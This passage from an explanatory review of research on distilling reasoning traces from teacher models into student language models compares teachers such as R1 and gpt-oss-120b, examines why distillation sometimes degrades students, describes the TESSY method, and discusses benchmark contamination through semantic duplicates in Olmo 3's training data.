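Gains on harder tests depended on the student. Selection raised Qwen3-14B's scores on the two AIME exams by 8 and 12.5 points compared with a random choice. For Llama-3.1-8B, it added 2.5 points on each AIME exam and almost 13 on MATH500. The selected traces also raised the average score on GPQA-Diamond from 35.3% to 40.4%, although every trace was about mathematics. Answer format may account for part of that gain, as in earlier experiments.

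Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, argue that a trace can suit a student without being quick to learn from. They estimate how fast the loss would fall at the start of training:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2}{L}$$

Here *L* is the loss and ∇*L* is its gradient, the direction and steepness of its change with the student's weights. With very small training steps, the loss shrinks at a rate of *ρ* times its current value. Yu and colleagues report that choosing traces this way works better than earlier selection methods, including the rank-surprisal ratio. But loss only measures how well the student predicts the teacher's text, not how well it solves new problems.

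### The opposite result for GPT-OSS

In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected about 500,000 difficult mathematics problems, had R1 and gpt-oss-120b solve each one, and kept only the traces with correct answers. They then trained four base models on each teacher's traces. The loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 for R1's traces and about 0.6 for gpt-oss-120b's. The students therefore predicted R1's text much better, but they did better on the harder tests after training on gpt-oss-120b's traces.

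Each cell gives the score after training on R1's traces, followed by the score after training on gpt-oss-120b's. BeyondAIME is a set of problems meant to be harder than AIME. The average also includes AIME 2024 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament.

| Student | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 / 95.0 | 44.8 / 46.7 | 16.7 / 23.9 | 49.5 / 54.6 |
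| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.4 / 98.8 | 73.5 / 77.7 | 37.7 / 45.9 | 71.5 / 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.2 / 94.8 | 18.3 / 41.3 | 4.5 / 21.8 | 29.5 / 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.8 / 96.2 | 54.0 / 58.9 | 24.5 / 32.5 | 57.4 / 62.7 |

For the three Qwen students, MATH500 would have shown no difference between the teachers, but on BeyondAIME the difference was 7 to 8 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence about transfer to harder problems than the Fudan group's averages are.

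Li and colleagues attribute the low loss to the routine text in R1's traces, which lowers the average. About 75% of the tokens in these traces have almost no loss after training, and many of them are routine steps in a calculation. Words that begin a new line of thought have a high loss with both teachers, but R1's traces contain more routine text between them.

They think R1's traces transfer less well because R1 keeps switching between ideas. They had another model label every reasoning step in 100 traces from each teacher. New proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. After one proposal, R1 moved straight to another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b. The trained students showed the same pattern. On a problem about where a rotated parabola crosses the original one, Qwen3-8B trained on R1's traces offered one guess after another, many beginning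 with "Perhaps", and put off the calculation. However, the labelling instructions listed "Perhaps" as a sign of a new proposal, so some of the measured difference may come from wording.

Two further tests support the explanation. When Li and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace, students of gpt-oss-120b got clearly worse, while students of R1 barely changed and sometimes improved. They also sorted R1's traces by how often they contained words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest such words raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, and training it on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest 20% of traces instead lowered it to 54.5%, so shorter traces don't explain the gain.

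The filter closed only about 40% of the gap between the two teachers for Qwen3-8B, so branching is probably not the whole reason. Unfinished answers also account for part of the gap. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from 32,000 tokens to 96,000, R1's Qwen2.5-7B student rose from 49.5% to 54.9%, but the students of gpt-oss-120b still did better under the longer limit.

### Why the studies disagree

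A third comparison falls between the other two. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) trained two 12-billion-parameter base models on 242,000 problems that both teachers had solved correctly. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was nearly the same with either teacher. The largest difference was on AIME 2025, at 30.0% with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and 23.3% with the other, a gap of two problems.

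| Study | Problems | Length of training | gpt-oss-120b compared with R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan group | 5,000 | Same number of passes | Worse for all five students, by 7 to 13 points |
| Shmidman and colleagues | 242,000 | Same number of updates | About equal for both students |
| Li and colleagues | About 500,000 | Nearly the same number of updates | Better for all four students, by 5 to 21 points |

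The choice of students can't explain the conflict, because the first and last studies both used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also used the same version of R1. Only Li and colleagues removed wrong answers, but that is unlikely to matter much. About 80% of the gpt-oss-120b traces in the Fudan experiment had correct answers, compared with 85% for R1, and filtering for correct answers didn't improve the Fudan group's selected data. Some of the tests differ, but both studies used MATH500, and Llama's advantage with gpt-oss-120b in the later study extends to that test.

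The amount of training is a more likely explanation. In the Fudan experiment, gpt-oss-120b's 5,000 traces contained about 13 million tokens and R1's about 60 million, and students made the same number of passes over each set. Shmidman and colleagues instead trained both students on about 11.5 billion tokens. Because gpt-oss-120b's traces averaged 3,500 tokens and R1's averaged 15,500, that works out at nearly 14 passes over gpt-oss-120b's data and 3 over R1's. If Li and colleagues also packed several traces into each training sequence, their students would likewise have seen the shorter traces more often. But when Li and colleagues extended training to 4,500 updates, by which point scores had levelled off, gpt-oss-120b kept its lead, so more passes over its traces can't easily explain the whole advantage.

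The results may conflict because students need practice with an unfamiliar style. A student trained on 5,000 short traces may still be learning to imitate phrases like "no extra trick" when training ends, while 500,000 problems give it time to get used to the style, so the quality of the reasoning matters more. Liu and colleagues similarly found that harder problems became more useful as the amount of data grew. Llama-3.1-8B fits this account. GPT-OSS traces were especially unfamiliar to it at the start, and it gained the most from them in the large experiment. In the Fudan experiment, it scored 28.5% with 5,000 selected traces and 41.5% with a combined set of 55,000 traces from all eleven teachers. Qwen3-14B, which had less to learn, scored 78.6% with the selected set and 72.7% with the combined one.

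This remains a hypothesis, because none of the three studies compared the two teachers at several dataset sizes. Li and colleagues also trained the two students common to both studies at five times the Fudan group's learning rate, which would speed up adaptation to a new style. All the students were base models, so the results may not apply to a student that already has its own style of reasoning.

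Loss can also be low because the student model has already been trained on the teacher's traces. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B, one of the students in Shmidman and colleagues' experiment, had already been trained on R1's traces, and its loss on them started low and hardly changed. That can't be why Li and colleagues measured such a low loss for Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models, which came out before R1.

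### More solutions from a cheaper teacher

All these comparisons give each teacher the same number of problems or traces, regardless of cost. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, asked which teacher is better for the same amount of computing. Generating a token takes about 2*P* operations for a model with *P* parameters. If the solutions are equally long, the number of solutions *S* that each teacher can write on the same budget satisfies

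$$S_{\text{small}} = \frac{P_{\text{large}}}{P_{\text{small}}}\, S_{\text{large}}$$

Gemma2-9B can therefore write three solutions for every one from Gemma2-27B. With three attempts per problem against one, the smaller model solved 11 percentage points more of the MATH training problems and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. However, in a sample that Bansal and colleagues read themselves, the share of solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning was 7 percentage points higher for the smaller model.

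The students still did better with the smaller model's solutions. Gemma-7B's accuracy on MATH was 6% higher in relative terms, which is less than 2 percentage points. Even Gemma2-27B learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own. Gemma-7B's advantage held on Functional MATH, which changes the numbers in MATH problems, but this benchmark tests for memorised answers more than for the ability to solve harder problems.

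The gains were larger with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. Bansal and colleagues bought 35 solutions from Flash for the price of one from Pro. Flash then solved 81% of the training problems and Pro solved 61%. Gemma-7B scored 32% higher in relative terms when trained on Flash's data than on Pro's. Training on five Flash solutions for each one from Pro, at about a seventh of the cost, also beat training on Pro's data.

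Students learned more from the stronger teacher when both teachers wrote the same number of solutions, so the weaker teacher's advantage came from writing more of them. Quantity doesn't explain the Fudan result, because QwQ-32B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking were better teachers than R1 for most students with only one trace per problem. Extra attempts also help less when the teacher rarely fails. All eleven of the Fudan group's teachers solved about 78% to 86% of the training problems in a single attempt, so they had less to gain from trying again than Gemini 1.5 Pro did in Bansal and colleagues' work. Bansal and colleagues' results were also less consistent for programming, and for mathematics when they had no known answers to filter out the weaker model's mistakes.

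## Students that were already well trained and got worse

Distillation can undo some of an instruct or reasoning model's earlier training. This damage is easy to miss when a study leaves out the scores from before distillation, as did the well-known comparison of teachers that Kajitsuka and colleagues reexamined. In another experiment, a strong 8-billion-parameter reasoning model lost more than half of its score on a difficult programming test after training on a much larger model's solutions.

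### Short traces for small students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested whether small students learn best from the strongest teachers. They trained ten instruct models for two passes over solutions to problems from the MATH training set. One experiment compared long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other compared a large and a small teacher, the 72- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which both write short solutions.

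The table gives the students' scores after training, in percent, averaged over MATH, GSM8K, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
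| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. The three smallest students also did better with the smaller teacher. Researchers call this a capacity gap, meaning that a student learns less from a teacher whose abilities are too far above its own.

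The evidence is much stronger for trace length than for teacher size. On the 5,000 test problems in MATH, the 1.5B student scored 52.3% after training on short traces and 41.6% after training on long ones. Switching between the 72B and 3B teachers changed its scores on MATH and GSM8K by less than half a point. For the 0.5B student, five AMC questions account for most of the 3.5-point difference between the two teachers. With teachers from the Llama and Gemma families, small students did not consistently do better with larger or smaller teachers.

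The test settings may also have hurt students trained on long traces. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Luo and colleagues avoided it because models that write long answers tend to repeat themselves with it. In one of Li's examples, a student trained on long traces repeated the same thoughts and never stopped. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports a similar problem at Mistral, where ordinary SFT on a mixture of short and long traces left a 3-billion-parameter model verbose, repetitive and sometimes unable to finish. Training it to match a larger model's token probabilities reduced the problem.

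Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the knowledge to follow a strong teacher's reasoning. Long traces hurt a 1.5B model with extra mathematical training much less than the general model of the same size. They also ran the trained students' answers through the original models to find the tokens those models ranked lowest. Most were words like "wait", "but" and "let", which suggests that training had changed the students' style more than their mathematics.

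Their remedy was to mix one long trace with every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B then averaged 45.9%, compared with 43.4% when trained on short traces alone and 40.3% on long traces alone. Its answers averaged about 1,250 tokens, while those of the model trained on short traces averaged 580 and those of the model trained on long traces averaged 3,380. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8%, about 6 points more than using either teacher's solutions alone.

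### What the scores before training revealed

Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated both experiments for the six Qwen students, using the published code and data, and also tested each student before training. In most cases distillation had lowered the score, so the original study had mostly compared how far scores fell. A small student that scored higher after training on short traces may have lost less ability rather than learned more.

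They also found another explanation for the success of mixing. Ordinary distillation had used batches of 2 examples, while the mixed runs had processed 5 at a time and combined four such groups before each update. With *N* examples and two passes, the number of updates was

$$\frac{2N}{2} = N \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2N}{5 \times 4} = \frac{N}{10}$$

respectively. Students trained on the mixture had changed their weights a tenth as often, which gave them fewer chances to lose what they already knew. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the larger batches for ordinary distillation too, a 7B student trained only on the 72B teacher's solutions did as well as one trained on the mixture, or better. They ran this check only on the mixture of large and small teachers. The mixture of long and short traces might still have a real advantage, but the published comparison can't show it.

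A lack of data may also explain at least some of the small students' apparent inability to learn from long traces. Li's training set for the trace-length experiment had only 5,383 problems, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments even 8,000 long traces were too few.

A drop in performance after distillation isn't always permanent. Luo and colleagues went on to train students of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. Students distilled on 8,000 long traces still did worse than those that had skipped distillation, but students distilled on 128,000 did better, including the 0.5B student, which distillation alone had made worse.

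### Fifteen tasks with room to improve

There are two further objections to using the original study to choose a teacher. Li and colleagues kept only problems that both teachers solved. This allows a fair comparison of how the teachers write, but it removes one of the stronger teacher's main advantages, its ability to supply solutions to more problems and to harder ones. Li and colleagues also included students larger than their teachers, such as a 32B model learning from a 3B model, which developers who want a cheaper model would have no reason to do.

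Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore designed a new experiment around Big-Bench Hard. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers' average score was more than 30 points above the students'. These included sorting words, completing sequences of brackets and tracking objects as people swap them. Most tasks had 150 training problems and 100 test problems. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, always fewer than their teachers, and each trained on every training problem its teacher had solved.

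This time distillation usually worked. The students averaged about 43% before training and 67% to 69% afterwards, depending on the teacher. But they were tested on the same kinds of task they had trained on, so these gains don't show transfer to harder problems.

The next table gives the 1.5B student's scores, in percent, on four of the tasks. The scores after training are averages over three random seeds. In the last two columns, the short traces came from the 32B model and the long ones from QwQ-32B-Preview.

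| Task | Before | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | 32B, short | QwQ, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing bracket sequences | 1.0 | 13.0 | 49.7 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Working out dates | 53.0 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether arguments are valid | 53.0 | 57.0 | 61.3 | 54.7 | 59.7 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 64.4 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 65.5 | 70.1 |

The choice of teacher made a large difference only for the bracket task, where the 72B model solved 90 of the training problems and the 14B model solved 49. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used only the problems that both teachers had solved, the average gap between the two teachers' students shrank from 18.5 points to about 3. They conclude that a stronger teacher helps mainly by supplying more data. However, the weaker teacher couldn't solve the extra problems, so their difficulty may have mattered as much as their number.

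Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for a capacity gap by checking whether the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students and lost this advantage as the students grew. This pattern appeared in 8 of the 11 tasks on which distillation consistently helped when they compared the 14B and 72B teachers, but in only 2 of 10 when they compared short and long traces, and in 1 of 5 with teachers from the Gemma family. They accept that the gap exists but argue that it doesn't consistently determine which teacher is better.

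Eight of eleven tasks is a majority, so these results don't refute a gap based on teacher size. The experiment is a weak test of the original claim about trace length because its long traces weren't very long. Students trained on them wrote about 340 to 450 tokens per answer on average, while Li's 3B student wrote more than 3,000.

Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend measuring the student's score before training and going ahead only if distillation improves on it. They advise choosing the stronger of two candidate teachers if they differ substantially in ability; if they are similar, the choice can depend on cost and trace length. A quick way to find promising tasks is to look for a gap of at least 30 points between teacher and student when both see a few worked examples in the prompt. None of Li's mathematics tests had a gap that large. The gap on counting objects was just under 30 points,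 and distillation lowered the 7B student's score on that task from 82% to between 40% and 56%.

The advice is based on one benchmark and mostly on single training runs. With 100 test questions, the standard error of a 60% score is about 5 points, so many of the differences on individual tasks are small enough to be noise. The runs with three seeds did not change the conclusions for those four tasks, but they covered only the three smallest students.

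### A reasoning model that got worse at programming

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with a much stronger student. They wanted to make Qwen3-8B, which already writes long traces, better at programming. They collected 80,000 programming-contest questions, about 37,000 of them distinct, and used GPT-OSS-120B to solve them. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the solutions for nine passes.

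The student got worse at the subject it was training on. Its score fell from 18.75% to 8.73% on OJBench, and from 25.35% to 22.10% on LiveCodeBench-Pro, a harder collection of contest problems than the original LiveCodeBench.

Huang and colleagues then tried other ways of dividing the writing between the two models. The table shows the student's scores in percent, with their proposed method, TESSY, in the last row.

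| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | 25.4 | 18.8 | 60.2 | 76.7 | 69.2 | 69.8 |
| Teacher only | 22.1 | 8.7 | 55.8 | 76.9 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 24.4 | 12.5 | 54.3 | 77.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 21.4 | 14.0 | 60.4 | 74.8 | 64.5 | 69.4 |
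| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.3 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 72.0 | 62.3 | 67.8 |
| Student, best of five chosen by the teacher | 26.1 | 18.3 | 60.6 | 75.4 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| **Both, taking turns (TESSY)** | 36.7 | 25.4 | 59.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 69.8 |

Training on the student's own best solutions did little harm but taught it almost nothing. Only TESSY clearly improved programming, adding 11.3 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro, 6.7 on OJBench, and 6 to 8 on two other releases of LiveCodeBench. Mathematics and science scores barely moved, apart from a marginal gain of 3.8 points on AIME 2024, so there is little sign that the improvement transferred to other subjects.

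### How the two models take turns

TESSY divides a trace into problem-solving text, such as code, calculations and deductions, and connecting phrases, such as "okay, let's see" or "but wait". The teacher writes the former and the student the latter. In symbols, each token *y<sub>i</sub>* comes from

$$y_i \sim \begin{cases} P_{\text{teacher}} & \text{if token } i \text{ is part of the problem-solving} \\ P_{\text{student}} & \text{if token } i \text{ is part of a connecting phrase} \end{cases}$$

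Nobody knows in advance where one kind of text will end and the other begin, so the program lets each model write slightly too much and then deletes the excess:

1. The student starts the trace, usually with a stock opening phrase.
2. The model whose turn it is writes up to 20 tokens.
3. A small classifier labels each of these tokens. If it is the student's turn, the program deletes everything from the first problem-solving token onwards. If it is the teacher's turn, it deletes everything from the first connecting token onwards.
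4. If the program has deleted anything, the other model continues from that point. Otherwise the same model writes another 20 tokens.
5. When the reasoning is finished, the student writes the whole final answer.

One question asks for the fewest operations needed to delete a string when each operation can remove any part that reads the same forwards and backwards. The student writes "For example", and the teacher adds a formula for removing one letter by itself. The student then writes "Alternatively, here's an idea", and the teacher continues with a formula for pairing that letter with a later one.

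Each of the two models has its own classifier, built from a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. To train them, Huang and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B mark the connecting phrases in 100,000 passages from each model's reasoning. Classifiers trained on 500 examples worked almost as well.

This method replaces the parts of the teacher's text least familiar to the student and keeps the rest, which makes up about 78% of the tokens in the finished data. Methods such as the rank-surprisal ratio, by contrast, can only choose among complete traces.

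Both the reasoning and the final answers had to stay close to the student's own style. When the teacher wrote the final answers, the student's scores dropped to 24.4% on LiveCodeBench-Pro and 11.9% on OJBench, which removed more than 80% of TESSY's advantage over ordinary distillation. Having the student write only the final answers wasn't enough either, as the table shows.

### Why the students got worse

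Kajitsuka and colleagues list several possible causes, including forgetting, a mismatch in style, and teacher solutions that are worse than the data the student's developer had used. They also found that students declined less when trained with fewer updates.

Poor teacher text could plausibly explain why Li's students got worse. The Qwen2.5 instruct models had already been carefully trained, and solutions from a 3B model may well have been worse than their earlier training data. Poor teacher text can't easily explain why Qwen3-8B got worse, because TESSY improved the same student with data written mostly by the teacher.

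Length is harder to rule out. The solutions GPT-OSS-120B wrote alone were on average about 7,600 tokens longer than the ones it wrote together with the student. When Huang and colleagues capped solutions at 40,000 tokens, the two models working together scored 11 points higher on OJBench than GPT-OSS-120B alone. With a cap of 64,000, the teacher alone was slightly ahead. Qwen3-8B also had a 40,000-token limit on the tests, so a student that had learned to write at the teacher's length might often have reached the limit before finishing. TESSY changed both style and length, so its success doesn't show which change mattered more.

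The number of updates can't fully explain why some students got worse. TESSY's student made as many passes over as many examples as the student that got worse. Luo and colleagues increased the batch size along with the amount of data, so students trained on 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 traces all made about 4,000 updates at the same learning rate. But the 14B student got worse with the smallest set and much better with the other two. More updates probably increase the damage when the data is too limited or fits the student badly.

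Restricting how much the weights could change didn't protect Qwen3-8B either. Huang and colleagues tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When trained on the teacher's solutions this way, the model did even worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

There is good evidence for forgetting. Huang and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on the teacher's solutions, and their published differences imply that it scored about 7.3% on OJBench. The reasoning model ended at 8.7% after the same training, so it lost nearly all of its original advantage on this test. DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model started lower and improved, going from 5.8% to 11.4% on OJBench after training on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions. Size may also help, since Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger reasoning model, gained 1 to 2 points from the teacher's text.

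A lower score doesn't always mean that a model has lost a skill. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry answers without reasoning traces. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace for only 60% of GSM8K questions. It scored 98% on those questions and 80% overall. It may have kept the ability to reason but used it less often, although the questions on which it wrote a trace may also have been easier. Adding a teacher's traces to the chemistry data largely prevented the problem in Qwen3-8B, but with the same change Olmo-3-7B wrote complete traces for only 22% of GSM8K questions.

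Comparing teachers gives some support to the idea of a style mismatch. TESSY beat ordinary distillation on OJBench by 1 point when the teacher was a larger Qwen3 model, by 3.5 points with DeepSeek-R1 and by almost 17 with GPT-OSS-120B. But Huang and colleagues also compared word frequencies and found that R1's text was no more similar to the student's than GPT-OSS-120B's was. If style explains the difference between those two teachers, it must involve more than word choice.

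Asking the teacher to imitate the student's style didn't solve the problem. Using a separate system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each question) for the new training data and the tests helped more, raising LiveCodeBench-Pro to about 24.7% and OJBench to 14.0%. Both scores were still below where the student had started. (Huang and colleagues' text gives these two changes in the opposite order, which doesn't fit their main results.)

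Training a model on its own correct solutions can also make it worse. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 such solutions. Its AIME 2024 score fell slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when the model had written the solutions without help. When it had been shown a correct solution before writing its own, the score fell to 20.2%, and its MATH500 score fell from 92.2% to 65.5%.

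Seeing the solution made the model write more confidently. In a separate sample of 100 problems, its answers contained about 9 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" when it had seen a full solution, and 183 when it had not. Kim and colleagues argue that these words help the model notice and correct mistakes, and that training on confident solutions suppresses them. The guided solutions were also only about a sixth as long, so the missing words may not be the only cause of the decline. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tried to remove only the expressions of uncertainty from a model's own traces. After training on 800 of the edited traces, a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 50% to 30% on AIME 2024.

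These results fit Qwen3-8B's losses after it trained on solutions it had written after being given the teacher's answer. They also suggest that TESSY may have worked because it kept the student's own connecting phrases, such as "but wait", which may lead the student to check a step. Huang and colleagues instead treat these phrases as irrelevant to solving the problem.

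## Gains that come from overlap with the test

When distillation raises a student's score, part of the gain may come from training problems that match the test problems. Developers usually remove exact copies, but semantic duplicates, which are the same problems worded differently, are much harder to find. Teacher-written data is likely to contain them because public benchmarks are probably in the teacher's own training data. When the teacher writes new problems or rewords old ones, some may have the same solutions as test problems.

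In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a model's training data for such duplicates and measured how much they raise scores. They have strong evidence that duplicates are common, but weaker evidence that the resulting gains are superficial. In competition mathematics, most of the gain from distillation also appears on exams held after the models were built.

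### The same problem in different words

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They found this pair in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Source | Task |
|---|---|
| Test item (MBPP) | In a string of 0s and 1s, find the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any substring |
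| Training item | In a list of whole numbers, find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers |

Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the test item into the training item. In 10010001, the best substring is 001000, with five 0s and one 1, so the answer is 4. Both tasks can be solved by adding up the numbers from left to right and starting again from zero whenever the total becomes negative. A student that had seen only the training item would still have to find the conversion, so this pair stretches the definition a little. Other pairs are closer, such as an MBPP task that asks for a Python function to compute the volume of a sphere, where the training data has the same function in C (with a bug, because C rounds 4/3 down to 1).

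Most developers' filters look for shared text, such as a run of 13 words or 50 characters, and these pairs have almost none. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had confirmed, and the table gives the percentage of pairs each filter removed. CodeForces is a set of problems from a programming-contest website.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
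| GPT-4 (shared run of 50 characters) | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3 (shared run of 13 words) | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| All tested methods combined | 10.9 | 0.6 |

The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work. Olmo's developers had already filtered their data, which probably removed many of the pairs with the most similar wording before the search began.

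### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Few developers publish their training data, which is why the researchers chose Olmo 3. They searched all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A separate model converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

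$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

For each test item, they took the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 of these per dataset, either the closest or a random sample. It counted a text as a duplicate if it posed the same task as the test item or a more general one, or supplied the main idea of the solution. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the duplicates Flash had flagged.

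Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate among its closest matches, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

To measure Gemini's errors as a judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training item was more general than the test item. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

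Because misses were more common than false alarms, Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds. But false alarms add up when a single duplicate is enough to count a test item as contaminated. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 unrelated texts is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99\%$$

The second judge should have caught many of these. Counting only the closest match is safer, and by that measure about 90% of MBPP tasks and 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate. The overlap with MBPP is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, but the 76% for CodeForces is less certain.

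The search also found exact copies of test questions. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data included about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported that the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. They have since corrected the error.

### Training on duplicates of half a test

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half. They created duplicates of one half, had Claude Opus 4.5 write traces for them, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on the duplicates and their traces. They then tested the fine-tuned model on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark.

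They made the duplicates differently for each benchmark:

- From **MuSR**, the researchers used only the murder mysteries, each of which has two suspects and is based on a tree of facts. They wrote new stories from the same trees, in some cases after replacing the facts about the innocent suspect.
- **ZebraLogic** puzzles ask who has which colour, drink or pet. The researchers reworded them, shuffled the clues or swapped the categories, for instance changing colours to shapes.
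- **MBPP** tasks got new wordings and alternative Python solutions.

The table shows accuracy in percent. "Seen" is the half whose duplicates were in the training data. The related benchmarks are TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen | Unseen | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
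| | New stories, innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Reworded, shuffled and swapped | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the student gained more than 20 points on both halves, whether it trained on copies or duplicates. On ZebraLogic, only exact copies clearly helped, and training on the most heavily altered puzzles lowered the score by almost 9 points. The researchers suspect that these puzzles and their traces were too different from the test. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo had already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles.

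On MBPP, exact copies improved scores almost only on the seen half, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points, but with about 210 tasks in each half, the gain on the unseen half could be noise.

Real training sets contain far fewer duplicates, so the group also tried a more realistic rate. About 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% for MBPP were duplicates, which gives

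$$0.40 \times 0.001 = 0.0004$$

or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. After ten passes, accuracy on the unseen mysteries was as follows.

| Starting model | Without duplicates | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B base | 51.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 59.0 | 68.9 |
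| Qwen3.5-9B base | 63.3 | 74.7 |

The gains of 10 to 11 points are statistically significant, but the duplication rate is realistic only for each item separately. Duplicating 125 items at once made murder mysteries 5% of the training data, though the researchers had found none in the parts of Olmo's data they searched. The rate also comes from MBPP, whose basic programming tasks are very common. Before training, the three models scored 50% to 55% on these mysteries, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects, so the extra examples may simply have taught them how to approach the task. For Olmo, the gain also depends on when training stops. After five passes through the training data, the versions trained with and without duplicates both scored about 57%, and then the one without duplicates got worse.

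### Whether these gains are shallow

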